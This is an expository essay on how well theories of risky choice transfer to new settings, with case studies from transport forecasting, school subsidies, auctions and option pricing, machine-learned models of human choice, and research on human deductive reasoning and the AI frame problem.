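The table gives the 5th and 95th percentiles over all 1,892 ways of choosing one group for fitting and another for testing.

| Method | Transfer error ($) | Normalised transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
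| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The four methods are almost equally accurate in easy cases, but in bad cases the algorithms' errors in dollars are about twice as large as those of the economic models. Expected utility was the least accurate of the four in the setting where it was fitted, but it has the lowest upper limit for normalised error and loses the least accuracy in new settings.

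The ranges are also forecasts for a 45th group. Adding one group creates 88 new pairs, and even if all of them fell outside a given range, about 86 per cent of all 1,980 pairs would still be inside it. This is the guarantee implied by the formula in Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), a revision of the paper; the earlier version guaranteed only 81 per cent. Both guarantees assume that the new group comes from the same general population of experiments as the old ones, so they would not hold if, say, researchers had worked only in places where people were unusually easy to predict. The economic models' advantage in bad cases seems to depend less on this assumption, because prospect theory still had a lower worst-case error than the random forest when the researchers relaxed it.

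### New people or new lotteries

Andrews and colleagues found that the economic models help much more with new lotteries than with new people. One of the 14 papers they drew on covered 30 countries and used essentially the same 27 lotteries in all of them. When they repeated the analysis on those countries alone, the ranges for transfer error were indistinguishable across methods. In the 2025 revision, they also tried groups with no lotteries in common, and the economic models' advantage grew. This advantage therefore cannot be fully explained by flexible algorithms learning quirks of one group that do not apply to the next.

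A simplified example from the paper shows why. One group values a lottery with an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A utility of z^0.58 for z dollars fits this value, because 0.5 × 10^0.58 and 3^0.58 are both about 1.9. A decision tree that always predicts $3 fits it too. A second group values the same lottery at $4, so both predictions are $1 too low. A third group values a new lottery, which pays $20 with a 10 per cent chance and $10 otherwise, at $11. The utility curve predicts just under $11, while the tree still predicts $3.

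The tree's answer is absurd, since nobody would value a lottery at less than its worst prize. Expected utility rules this out without any data. A random forest can't, and it can never predict a value higher than the highest answer it was fitted to. The comparison is therefore a little unfair. An algorithm that predicted where the answer falls between the two prizes, instead of predicting dollars, would avoid the worst mistakes without using a theory of utility. The data fit this explanation. Three groups had seen only one pair of prizes, with varying probabilities. In transfers from those groups, the researchers' simplest predictive rule put the forest's error at 5.47 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.43 times in all other transfers. The gap also narrowed when the methods were fitted to three groups instead of one.

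These results conflict with *Risky Curves* less than they seem to. Andrews and colleagues fitted one curve to a whole group, whereas *Risky Curves* mostly questions whether a curve fitted to one person in one task will predict what she does in another. A group's average answer may be stable even if individuals' curves are not. The comparison also used only certainty equivalents, so it did not test whether a curve fitted to people's prices predicts their choices. Preference reversals show that the two can contradict each other. The comparison also did not include a separate model that values each gamble at its average payout, so it does not settle whether utility curves predict better than that simpler rule.

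Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, measures how much of a theory's predictive success remains when its parameters come from earlier literature instead of being fitted to the data. She compares the theory's error with the errors of a baseline that uses no information about behaviour and of the best possible prediction. If those two errors are 10 and 5, a fitted theory with an error of 6 achieves four fifths of the possible improvement over the baseline. If the theory's error is 7 with parameters from the literature, it achieves three fifths, and so keeps 75 per cent of its fitted success. On a set of lottery valuations from 2010, expected utility kept 85 per cent, prospect theory 66 per cent, and disappointment aversion only 3 per cent.

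Prospect theory still did better overall because it had been more successful to begin with. Einsiedler also found that the theories' formulas rule out very little conceivable behaviour, while the parameter values economists usually find rule out most of what the formulas allow. This supports the complaint that the formulas are too flexible, but it counts against the claim that the estimates are useless in other settings. However, her data also come from laboratory lotteries, much like those used to produce the estimates.

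### A railway and a school subsidy

Predicting choices under a new policy is harder, because no one has made them yet. In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden tried to predict how many commuters would use BART, a railway then being built around San Francisco. Planners at the time used gravity models, which treat travel between two zones like the attraction between two planets. These models could not easily handle a kind of transport that did not exist yet.

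McFadden modelled individuals instead. Each way of getting to work has a utility that depends on its cost, travel time, waiting time and so on, plus a part that varies between people and that the researcher cannot see. Under his assumptions about that hidden part, the probability that someone chooses option i is

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / (exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(Vₙ))

where V is the visible part of an option's utility. A railway that has not opened still has a planned fare and timetable, so its V can be calculated from how people weigh money and time on the journeys they already make.

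McFadden's team surveyed commuters before BART opened and interviewed the same people again in 1975. Access Magazine (2002) printed the forecast beside the result.

| Journey to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.1 too high |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | 2.7 too high |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | 1.2 too high |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | 4.1 too low |

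The official forecast for BART had been about 15 per cent. McFadden's result was impressive by comparison, but he wrote in Access Magazine that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to a station, and their forecast of bus use was too high by more than a fifth. His formula may have contributed, because in it a new option takes customers from all existing ones in proportion to their shares. If BART appealed mainly to bus passengers, the formula would predict too many people on buses and too few in cars, which is what happened.

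A forecast for one railway is also limited evidence that McFadden's methods work elsewhere. According to a comment in Access Magazine (2016), few later forecasts for railways in other American cities came close to the actual numbers, although his methods were available to everyone. Planners who want a railway may prefer an optimistic forecast, so these errors do not necessarily mean the theory failed.

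Mexico's PROGRESA programme allowed a cleaner test. From the late 1990s it paid poor families whose children attended school, and the government chose at random which villages would get the money first. In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) built a model of parents' decisions about schooling and fertility. They estimated the model without data on families' behaviour under the subsidy, then predicted the subsidy's effect and compared the prediction with the experimental results.

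They could do this because children's wages varied. Suppose a family earns 100 and its child could earn 20. With a subsidy of 8, it has 108 if the child goes to school and 120 if the child works. A family with no subsidy that earns 108 and whose child could earn 12 has the same two options. So a researcher can predict how the first family will respond to the subsidy by observing families like the second, as long as parents care only about the money and not, for example, about the government's apparent approval of schooling.

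The predicted effects tracked the experimental ones. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to design a subsidy that they calculated would increase schooling more at a similar cost. The experiment could not test that proposal, but it gave some reason to trust the model. Andrews and colleagues cite similar evidence from a 2019 study by Gechter and colleagues, in which models built on economic theory gave better recommendations about cash transfers in new places than black-box algorithms did.

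BART and PROGRESA were both new, but the researchers could describe each in terms of things people already dealt with, such as fares, minutes and wages. There is much less reason to trust the theory's predictions when they can't do this.

### Other societies and other ways of learning the odds

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knows this should offer almost nothing. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich et al., 2001) reports results from this and similar games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. No society behaved as the selfish model predicted. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to more than half among the Lamalera,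 whale hunters in Indonesia. People in some New Guinea groups refused even offers of more than half.

This evidence counts against the assumption that people are selfish, but not against expected utility, which allows people to value fairness or dislike being in someone's debt. Henrich and colleagues suggested that accepting a large gift in those New Guinea groups creates an obligation to repay it. A utility function could include this obligation, but nobody could have derived it from the axioms or estimated it from the choices of students in Pittsburgh. The researchers also had to discover that groups with more market trade and more cooperation in daily work tended to make higher offers.

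The way people learn about a risk also affects their choices. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) offered people either 3 points for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4 points. Among participants who read the probabilities, just over a third chose the risky option. Others learned about the options by pressing two buttons as often as they liked and seeing the results, and almost nine in ten of them chose the risky one.

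Luck with small samples explains much of this description-experience gap. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has about a 58 per cent chance of getting nothing once or not at all, so the button will usually look safer than it is. A critic can say that these participants held different beliefs, which expected utility permits. A 2018 meta-analysis by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig found that sampling error was a major cause of the gap but not the only one. Either way, weights estimated from printed lotteries, including all those in the 44 groups, may be a poor guide to the choices of drivers or farmers who learn about risks from experience.

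Experience can also bring people closer to the theory. In *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, John List (2004) gave visitors to a sports-card market a mug or a chocolate bar and offered to swap it for the other. If the items were given out at random and people had no attachment to the one they held, about half should have swapped. Inexperienced consumers tended to keep what they had, as prospect theory predicts, while people with long experience of trading cards behaved much more as standard theory predicts. They had no particular experience of trading mugs, so the habit seems to have transferred from trading cards. But people who don't grow attached to their possessions may be more likely to become traders, so trading experience may not have caused the difference.

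### Markets built to fit the model

A theory can also predict well because someone has arranged the setting to suit it. When the United States began to auction radio spectrum in 1994, the government adopted rules proposed by economists including Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee. A licence for one city is often worth more to a company that also holds the neighbouring ones, so the auction kept all the licences open to bids until bidding had stopped on every one. Companies also had to keep bidding to remain eligible, so they could not wait to see what others would do. The rules thus gave bidders much of what the cook in Savage's omelette example had to work out for himself, such as a list of options and the consequences of each.

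Bidders still found moves that were not on the list. Paul Klemperer (2002), in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, describes a later auction in which U S West and McLeod were competing for licence number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in round thousands, but U S West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa that McLeod had expected to win. The designers had treated the last digits of a bid as a trivial part of the price, but U S West used them to warn McLeod off Rochester. McLeod understood the threat and gave up on that licence.

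In finance, traders helped make a model accurate. *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) is a history of the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in 1973. An option is a right to buy or sell a share later at a price fixed now. The Black–Scholes formula, also published in 1973, calculates what an option should cost from several known quantities and one unknown, the share's volatility (how much its price fluctuates). Running the formula backwards gives the volatility that an option's market price implies. If the formula is right, all options on the same share that expire on the same day should imply the same volatility.

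At first, market prices often differed considerably from the formula. Then traders began to carry sheets of theoretical prices on to the trading floor and buy whatever looked cheap by comparison, which pushed prices towards the formula. By the 1980s, prices matched it very closely. MacKenzie and Millo argue that the theory helped to create the behaviour it described. They also note that trading became cheaper and borrowing easier in those years, which made the formula's assumptions more realistic, so the traders' use of it may not fully explain the closer match.

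The formula stopped matching option prices so well after the crash of October 1987, when American share prices fell by more than a fifth in a single day. It assumes that prices move smoothly enough for a trader to keep adjusting her position, and that volatility stays constant. Since the crash, options that protect against a large fall have cost more than the formula implies when the same volatility is used for every option. The decade of accurate prices before the crash showed that the formula worked while traders used it and markets stayed calm, but not that its assumptions about share prices were true.

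### Learning from very large datasets

Researchers can now collect enough choices to train models that are much more flexible than a random forest fitted to a few thousand answers. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on choices13k, an online dataset of more than 13,000 choice problems, and reported a more accurate theory of risky choice than any earlier one.

Tobias Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, tested how well such models transfer between datasets. When one gamble was plainly better than the other, online participants' choices were closer to an even split than expected, as if some people were not paying attention. Thomas and colleagues added a model of this noise to a network trained on a laboratory study. The combined model predicted the online choices better than any other model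 that had not been trained on them. The network trained on the online dataset, choices13k, had probably learned in part how carelessly people answer online surveys, which would not help it predict decisions in other settings, such as choosing a mortgage.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training the large language model Llama 3.1 on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. It still predicted choices well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story, added an option or moved to a type of task that was not in its training data.

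Critics doubt that this makes Centaur a general model of human choice. It usually predicts a person's next choice after seeing their actual earlier ones, which is easier than producing a whole sequence. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues (2025) report in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that Centaur's behaviour differed systematically from people's when it completed experiments by itself as an artificial participant. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to always give the same answer. A person would obey, but on some of these tasks Centaur still predicted the choices that participants had made under the original instructions. It may have been relying on patterns in the sequence of answers rather than on what the task required. If so, it could pass many out-of-sample tests and still fail when only the instructions change.

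Researchers have also begun to test whether a single utility function fits the choices of language models. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices were more consistent and fitted a utility function better. But Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the preferences models express in surveys of cultural values can change considerably with the format of the question, and that a model's answers on some issues poorly predicted its answers on others. The two studies used different questions, so both may be right. A utility function can summarise a model's answers to one style of prompt very well and still fail to predict its choices under another.

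## Human deduction outside the logic exercise

The wording of a problem affects how people deduce as well as how they choose. Most people fail a logic puzzle about letters and numbers, but most solve a very similar one about beer. If people reasoned by deductive logic, the topic should make no difference, because validity depends only on an argument's form.

### Four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the puzzle in the 1960s. Four cards on a table show D, F, 3 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

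Only a card with a D and some number other than 3 would break the rule. The right answer is to turn over the D, which might have the wrong number on its back, and the 7, which might have a D. The 3 is irrelevant, because no letter on its back could break the rule. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the first 128 students to try the puzzle chose the right cards. Of the 128, 46 per cent chose the equivalent of D and 3, and another 33 per cent chose only the equivalent of D. In later studies, about one person in ten has usually succeeded.

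People's errors don't seem to come from thinking the rule works in both directions, so that every 3 must also have a D. If they thought that, any of the four cards could break the rule, and they should turn over all of them, including the 7. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* notes that very few people answered correctly even when Wason explained, with examples, that the rule did not work in reverse.

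In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox tried the task with a rule that anyone drinking beer in a bar must be over 19. Each of the four cards now stood for a customer and showed either their drink or their age, and participants had to choose which customers to check. Most correctly chose the beer drinker and the customer who was too young. An everyday subject was not enough to produce this improvement. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* reports that rules about travel and postage had helped participants in earlier experiments but did not help the Americans Griggs and Cox tested.

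*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combines the results of 228 experiments and separates them by whether the rule was abstract, everyday (such as one linking destinations to means of transport) or deontic, meaning that it states what people may or must do. The table shows these results using the cards from the original puzzle.

| Rule | Experiments | D | D and 3 | D, 3 and 7 | D and 7 (correct) |
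|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 104 | 36% | 39% | 5% | 19% |
| Everyday | 44 | 23% | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| Deontic | 80 | 13% | 19% | 4% | 64% |

These percentages leave out everyone who chose a combination other than these four, so they overstate how many people succeed. In one abstract experiment with 351 participants, the correct combination made up 9 per cent of the answers that matched one of the four, but only 6 per cent of all answers.

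The deontic version is also a different task. With letters and numbers, participants have to find out whether a rule is true, whereas in the bar they take the rule for granted and look for people who are breaking it. A 16-year-old drinking beer breaks the licensing law but does not make it false. The comparison therefore shows that people can spot the relevant cases when they know what they are looking for, but not that they can do a piece of logic in one setting and not in another. They can also learn to spot these cases with abstract material. Khemlani (2018), in *50 years of the selection task*, summarises a later version of the meta-analysis, which found that participants who got feedback over repeated choices switched to looking for counterexamples.

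Groups solve the puzzle much more often than individuals do. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, a 2024 paper, cites three comparisons in which the success rate rose from 9 to 70 per cent, from 9 to 50 and from 20 to 63 when people discussed the puzzle together. If anyone who sees the answer can convince the others, a group of five will succeed whenever at least one member would have succeeded alone. The group success rate would then be 38 per cent where the individual rate is 9 per cent, and 67 per cent where it is 20. One persuasive member could therefore explain the third result, but not the other two unless the groups were much larger, so discussion itself seems to help. This fits a proposal by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, described by the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that people reason in words mainly to argue and persuade. But most of this research used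 participants from Western, educated societies.

### A library that might be closed

The card puzzle is unfamiliar and fairly difficult. Modus ponens, the inference from "if A then B" and A to B, is one of the easiest deductions, yet *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals* (Byrne, 1989) showed that people will withdraw it too.

*Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020) recounts an experiment in which participants were told that a woman has an essay to write, and that if she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library. Almost all concluded that she will study late in the library. When they were also told that she will study late there if she has a textbook to read, 96 per cent still drew that conclusion. But only 38 per cent did when the extra premise was instead "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library".

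Classical logic is monotonic, so neither extra premise should have removed the conclusion. The two premises have the same form, so form cannot explain why only one of them had this effect. Cariani and Rips compared several such experiments in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect* and found that about half of participants typically accept the conclusion after a premise like the one about opening hours. The effect persists when experimenters explicitly ask what must be true if the premises are true, so participants are not just reporting how confident they feel.

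In conversation, someone who brings up the library's opening hours suggests that it might be closed. *The suppression of Modus Ponens as a case of pragmatic preconditional reasoning* proposes that participants pick up this hint and lose confidence in the conclusion. This is a logical mistake only if the original premise means that an essay will keep her in the library whatever happens. Few people would mean that, since she can't study there when it is closed.

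Extra premises can also prevent fallacies. Given "if it was raining, Alicia got wet" and "Alicia got wet", many people infer that it was raining. They are less likely to do so after reading that she would also have got wet if she fell into a pond. Cariani and Rips caution that there is less evidence on this effect than on modus ponens. If the finding holds, the same readiness to think of other possibilities leads people away from classical logic in the library example and towards it in this one.

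### Bears in the far north

All these experiments require participants to accept premises from a stranger. In 1931 and 1932, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria and his colleagues gave similar problems to villagers in Central Asia, many of whom had never been to school. Luria explains in *The Making of Mind* that he wanted to see how people's thinking changed as collective farming and machinery transformed their lives.

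In one problem, people were told that precious metals do not rust and that gold is a precious metal, then asked whether gold rusts. Rozenberg Quarterly reports that people with some schooling easily repeated the problem as a whole, but people without any repeated it as separate statements and questions. One repetition began "Precious metals rust". A person who remembers the problem this way has no argument to evaluate, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of how well he reasons from premises.

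Other villagers understood the problem but declined to answer it. In the best-known exchange, the questioner said that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. The man replied that he had seen only a black bear and did not talk about what he had not seen. His refusal was itself a good deduction, made from his own premise instead of the questioner's. He spoke only about what he had seen, and he had not seen the bears of Novaya Zemlya, so he could not speak about them.

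The American psychologists Michael Cole and Sylvia Scribner found similar answers among unschooled villagers in Liberia. They concluded that researchers cannot tell how people reason from their answers to logic problems without knowing how those people understood the task (Cole and Scribner, 1974). Scribner later separated people who justified their answers by the premises from those who relied on what they knew about the world. When unschooled people relied on the premises, they nearly always answered correctly, but they relied on them much less often than people who had been to school.

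Luria attributed the villagers' answers to their way of life. Glozman reports in *A reproduction of Luria's expedition to central Asia* that when colleagues suggested repeating the study forty years later, Luria thought it pointless because education and cultural change must have removed the differences. His comparison can't isolate the effect of schooling, because the people who had been to school often also worked on the new collective farms. Villagers questioned by visitors from the city during collectivisation may also have had good reasons not to vouch for things they had not seen.

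Experiments with make-believe distinguish the ability to deduce from the willingness to accept a premise. In 1988 Maria Dias and Paul Harris gave young children problems with false premises, such as "All cats bark. Rex is a cat. Does Rex bark?" The children were much more likely to conclude that Rex barks if the experimenter presented the problem as make-believe, for example as a story about another planet. In 2005 Dias, Harris and Antonio Roazzi reported a similar improvement among adults in Brazil with little or no schooling.

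Asking people to imagine another planet takes a few seconds, which is too short to teach anyone logic. The participants must already have been able to make these simple inferences, so their earlier answers mostly reflected a different view of the task. Schooling may still teach an important skill, because pupils spend years practicing how to accept a premise for the sake of argument and ignore everything else they know, as the deductive model requires. This is useful in mathematics, but in a conversation about bears it is often better to ask how the speaker knows.

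### Four explanations

Philip Johnson-Laird, one of Wason's former students, thinks people reason by imagining possibilities, which he calls mental models. Given the card rule, they first imagine a card with a D and a 3. This leads them to choose the D, or the D and the 3. Some think further and imagine a card that would break the rule, which leads them to the 7. The theory predicts that anything that makes counterexamples easier to imagine will improve performance. It also predicts that people choose cards in combination rather than judging each one separately.

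The evidence supports this second prediction. In the experiment with 351 participants, 69 per cent chose the equivalent of D, 49 per cent chose 3, 26 per cent chose 7 and 19 per cent chose F. If they had decided about each card separately, about 71 people would have chosen only D and 3, but 99 did. Ragni and colleagues simulated each of the 228 experiments 10,000 times, assuming separate decisions, and found that the real answers were reliably more regular than the simulated ones.

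They also reported that the mental-model theory fitted the results better than its only remaining rival. David Kellen and Karl Christoph Klauer, who had helped develop that rival, replied that the theory often fails to fit the data and is "non-identifiable", according to an abstract reprinted in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020). A model is non-identifiable if different settings of its adjustable numbers produce the same predictions, so no amount of data can show which setting is right. Even a close fit would be weak evidence here, because the model has three adjustable numbers and only three independent results to match. The results are four percentages that add up to 100, so any three determine the fourth.

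Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that the usual choice of cards is rational, because people are trying to learn as much as possible about a rule that may or may not hold in the world. Suppose 10 per cent of the guests at a wedding ate oysters and 20 per cent of the guests fell ill. An investigator thinks it equally likely that everyone who ate oysters fell ill and that the oysters had nothing to do with the illness. She can question one guest. The table shows how much she can expect to learn, in bits, where one bit is enough to settle which hypothesis is true.

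| Guest | What she asks | Chance of "yes" if the rule holds | Chance of "yes" if oysters are irrelevant | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate oysters (D) | Did you fall ill? | 100% | 20% | 0.61 |
| Fell ill (3) | Did you eat oysters? | 50% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Stayed well (7) | Did you eat oysters? | 0% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Ate no oysters (F) | Did you fall ill? | 11% | 20% | 0.01 |

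A guest who stayed well corresponds to the 7. She could refute the rule, but most guests who stayed well ate no oysters under either hypothesis, so questioning her will probably reveal little. Questioning the guest who fell ill cannot refute the rule but is still more informative. The order in the table matches how often the 351 participants chose each card. If 70 per cent of guests had eaten oysters and 80 per cent had fallen ill, questioning the guest who stayed well would provide 0.49 bits, and questioning the one who fell ill only 0.03. The theory therefore predicts that people will choose the 7 more often when the events in the rule are common.

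This is a good account of how to investigate an illness, but Wason asked about only four cards, and turning over the 3 cannot help show whether the rule is true of those four. Oaksford and Chater must assume that participants treated the cards as a sample from a larger pack. That is plausible, but it means the participants answered a different question. *Optimal data selection*, a later restatement of the theory, presents the theory as an account of rules that make factual claims about the world, such as that a car starts when the driver turns the key. Ragni and colleagues object that the original theory predicts which pairs of cards people will tend to choose together, but not how often they will make each selection.

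On a probabilistic account, Byrne's participants took the first premise to mean that the woman will probably study late if she has an essay, and the mention of opening hours lowered that probability. This explains the result simply, but it is less clear why the effect should persist when participants are asked only for what must follow.

Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen still used logic, but a non-monotonic one, in which a new premise can overturn an earlier conclusion. They read the premise as "if she has an essay and nothing unusual prevents it, she will study late". Reasoners assume that nothing unusual is happening until they learn of something specific that could stop her. The premise about opening hours introduces such an obstacle, so they withdraw the conclusion. The premise about a textbook only adds another reason to study, so they keep it.

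The same logic explains why people commit fallacies and then stop. If the only reason they have heard for her studying late in the library is an essay, they assume there is no other reason, so when they learn she is in the library, they infer that she has an essay to write. Once they hear that she might have a textbook to read, they can infer only that she has one or the other. On the card puzzle, someone who thinks the rule allows exceptions has no reason to believe that one D with the wrong number would prove it false. The puzzle is easier when the rule is a law, because breaking a law doesn't make it false.

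However, the logic does not determine which premises describe obstacles and which describe further reasons. *If the library stays open* and *if she has a textbook to read* look the same to anyone who doesn't use their knowledge of libraries. *A Quantitative Symbolic Approach to Individual Human Reasoning* (2022) handles this by treating an essay or a textbook as sufficient for the conclusion and an open library as necessary, but a person has to supply those labels. The theory also needs to explain the 38 per cent who heard about the opening hours and still drew the conclusion.

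Leda Cosmides and John Tooby use evolution to explain the bar problem. They argue that natural selection gave humans a specialised ability to detect cheats, because cooperation would not have lasted if people could take benefits without giving anything in return. Their theory predicts that people will look for cheats even when logic requires something else. For example, the rule "if you fill the tank, you may borrow my car", read as a plain conditional, is broken when someone fills the tank and does not get the car. But people look for someone who took the car without filling the tank.

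That result is less decisive than it seems, because people often hear "if" as "only if" when someone grants permission. Sakama (2023), in *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming*, gives the example of a rule that a customer can drink alcohol if he is over 18, which people tend to rephrase as "only if he is over 18". If people take the car rule to mean that the driver may borrow the car *only* if he fills the tank, logic requires them to check the driver who did not fill it. *A cheater-detection module?* also criticises the evolutionary interpretation, calling such readings of the card task "dubious" in its subtitle. The bar is an awkward example for that interpretation, because being over 18 is not something a customer gives in exchange for a drink. Psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed a broader explanation, that people learn general rules for reasoning about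 permission, including that anyone who has not met the condition must not take the action.

The content of a reasoning task also affects how language models trained on text answer it, so such effects do not require an evolved mechanism in the reasoner. But people wrote that text, and the models may have learned patterns in it that result from human evolution, so these effects in models do not refute Cosmides and Tooby's account of humans.

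### Classical logic and other logics

Byrne's results are strong evidence that people do not simply apply classical logic to the literal words of the premises, but much weaker evidence that people do not use logic at all. Stenning and van Lambalgen describe a reasoner who follows exact rules, which depend only on form once she has interpreted the premises.

Cariani and Rips go further and defend the standard notion of validity. They think "if A then B" means that B holds in every relevant situation in which A holds, and that the conversation determines which situations are relevant. At first, nobody is thinking about nights when the library is closed, so people accept the premise about the essay. Mentioning the opening hours brings those nights into consideration, and in some of them she has an essay but does not study in the library. People then reject the conclusion because they no longer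 accept the premise. Modus ponens remains valid as long as the relevant situations stay the same throughout the argument.

Both accounts fit the answers people give in Byrne's experiment, but they explain them differently. Stenning and van Lambalgen hold that the rules of inference let people withdraw a conclusion when a new premise arrives, while Cariani and Rips hold that the meaning of the premises changes. It is hard to tell which account is right only by counting how many people accept the conclusion.

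This flexibility can make either account too easy to defend. If a theorist can choose an interpretation after seeing the answer, almost any answer will count as logical, just as any choice can look consistent if an economist can redescribe the options. Sakama's system offers eight ways of completing a set of conditionals, each of which permits different inferences. In his example, wet grass means that it rained or the sprinkler was on, so if the grass is wet and it did not rain, the sprinkler was on. The program draws this inference correctly once someone has chosen the completion and listed the two causes. But if the grass were wet because a neighbour had been washing his car, which is not a listed cause, the program would still conclude that the sprinkler was on.

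Researchers can guard against this by asking people how they understand the premises before testing what they conclude. For example, they could ask whether the woman might have an essay and still go home early. Rejecting the conclusion would then be consistent for someone who said yes, but a mistake, by their own reading of the premises, for someone who said no. Neither the question nor the test would explain how people come to think of a locked library, but not a power cut or a broken leg, when they hear a sentence about an essay.

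## Machines that reason by logic, and the problem of relevance

An engineer who wants a machine to reason about essays and libraries has to decide in advance whether it should also know about locked doors, power cuts and broken legs. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence (AI), proposed in the late 1950s that a program could store its knowledge as logical sentences and deduce what to do from them. In 1969 he and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty with this approach, which they called the frame problem. Specifying the effects of even a very simple action seemed to require an enormous number of sentences, most of them about things the action does not affect.

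### What painting leaves unchanged

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with two rules. Painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose a robot has a red chair in the house, paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. A person would conclude that there is now a blue chair in the garden. But the robot can deduce from the two rules only that the chair is in the garden, because the rules leave open whether moving a chair changes its colour.

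The obvious remedy is to add frame axioms, which state what each action leaves unchanged. This robot needs two, one for the colour of things it moves and one for the position of things it paints. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so the number of frame axioms is almost the number of actions multiplied by the number of properties. The table assumes that each action changes exactly two properties.

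| Actions | Properties | Frame axioms | Successor-state axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 280 | 30 |
| 100 | 500 | 49,800 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,998,000 | 5,000 |

The last column shows the saving from a method that the logician Raymond Reiter published in 1991. For each property, he wrote one axiom, called a successor-state axiom, listing everything that can change it. For colour, the axiom is roughly that an object has a certain colour after an action if and only if the action painted it that colour, or it already had that colour and the action did not paint it a different one.

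Moving does not appear in this axiom, so the robot can deduce that the chair is still blue in the garden. Axioms of this kind get longer as more actions affect a property, but nobody has to write anything about the actions that don't. (The count leaves out some routine axioms, such as those stating that painting and moving are different actions.)

The words "if and only if" make the saving possible, but they require the engineer to list every way a colour can change, much as Savage's theory requires a complete list of states. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone moving an object into a pot of paint. Reiter's axiom would give the wrong colour if it omitted this cause. The engineer would then have to rewrite the axiom, because in classical logic adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Reiter acknowledged this limit in the title of his paper, which calls his method "a simple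 solution (sometimes)".

### A gun that unloads itself

Other researchers wanted a machine that could assume an action changes nothing unless there is evidence to the contrary, without needing a list of exceptions. Classical logic cannot express a rule with open-ended exceptions, so in the 1980s they developed non-monotonic logics that could. In McCarthy's version, called circumscription, the engineer labels every departure from a default as abnormal, and the program considers only the histories in which as little as possible is abnormal.

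In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that this could go wrong with a three-step story, now called the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at Fred. Firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him. In the expected history, the gun stays loaded during the wait and Fred dies, so the only abnormal change after the loading is Fred's death. In another history, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives, so there is also only one abnormal change. Since neither history is more normal than the other, the program can't conclude that Fred is dead.

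The missing information was about causes. A gunshot explains why someone died, while waiting doesn't explain why a gun is no longer loaded. One early repair was to make the program assume that changes happen as late as possible, which keeps the gun loaded. This assumption works badly for reasoning about the past. If a driver parks her car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening, the program concludes that it was stolen at the last possible moment. Reiter's axioms avoid both mistakes as long as the engineer has listed what can unload a gun or remove a car.

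A full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, continuous change and indirect effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved". Few philosophers dispute that, but they adopted the name "frame problem" for a different problem.

### The spoon in the cup

The same entry describes a robot taking a teacup out of a cupboard. The robot must update its belief about where the cup is, but not its beliefs about the teapot or the temperature of the room. But if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot with fifty beliefs could check them all after every action, but one with as many beliefs as a person could not do so in a reasonable time. Most programs of this kind therefore updated only the facts that an action directly concerned, which McDermott called letting sleeping dogs lie. A robot that did this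 could easily lose track of the spoon.

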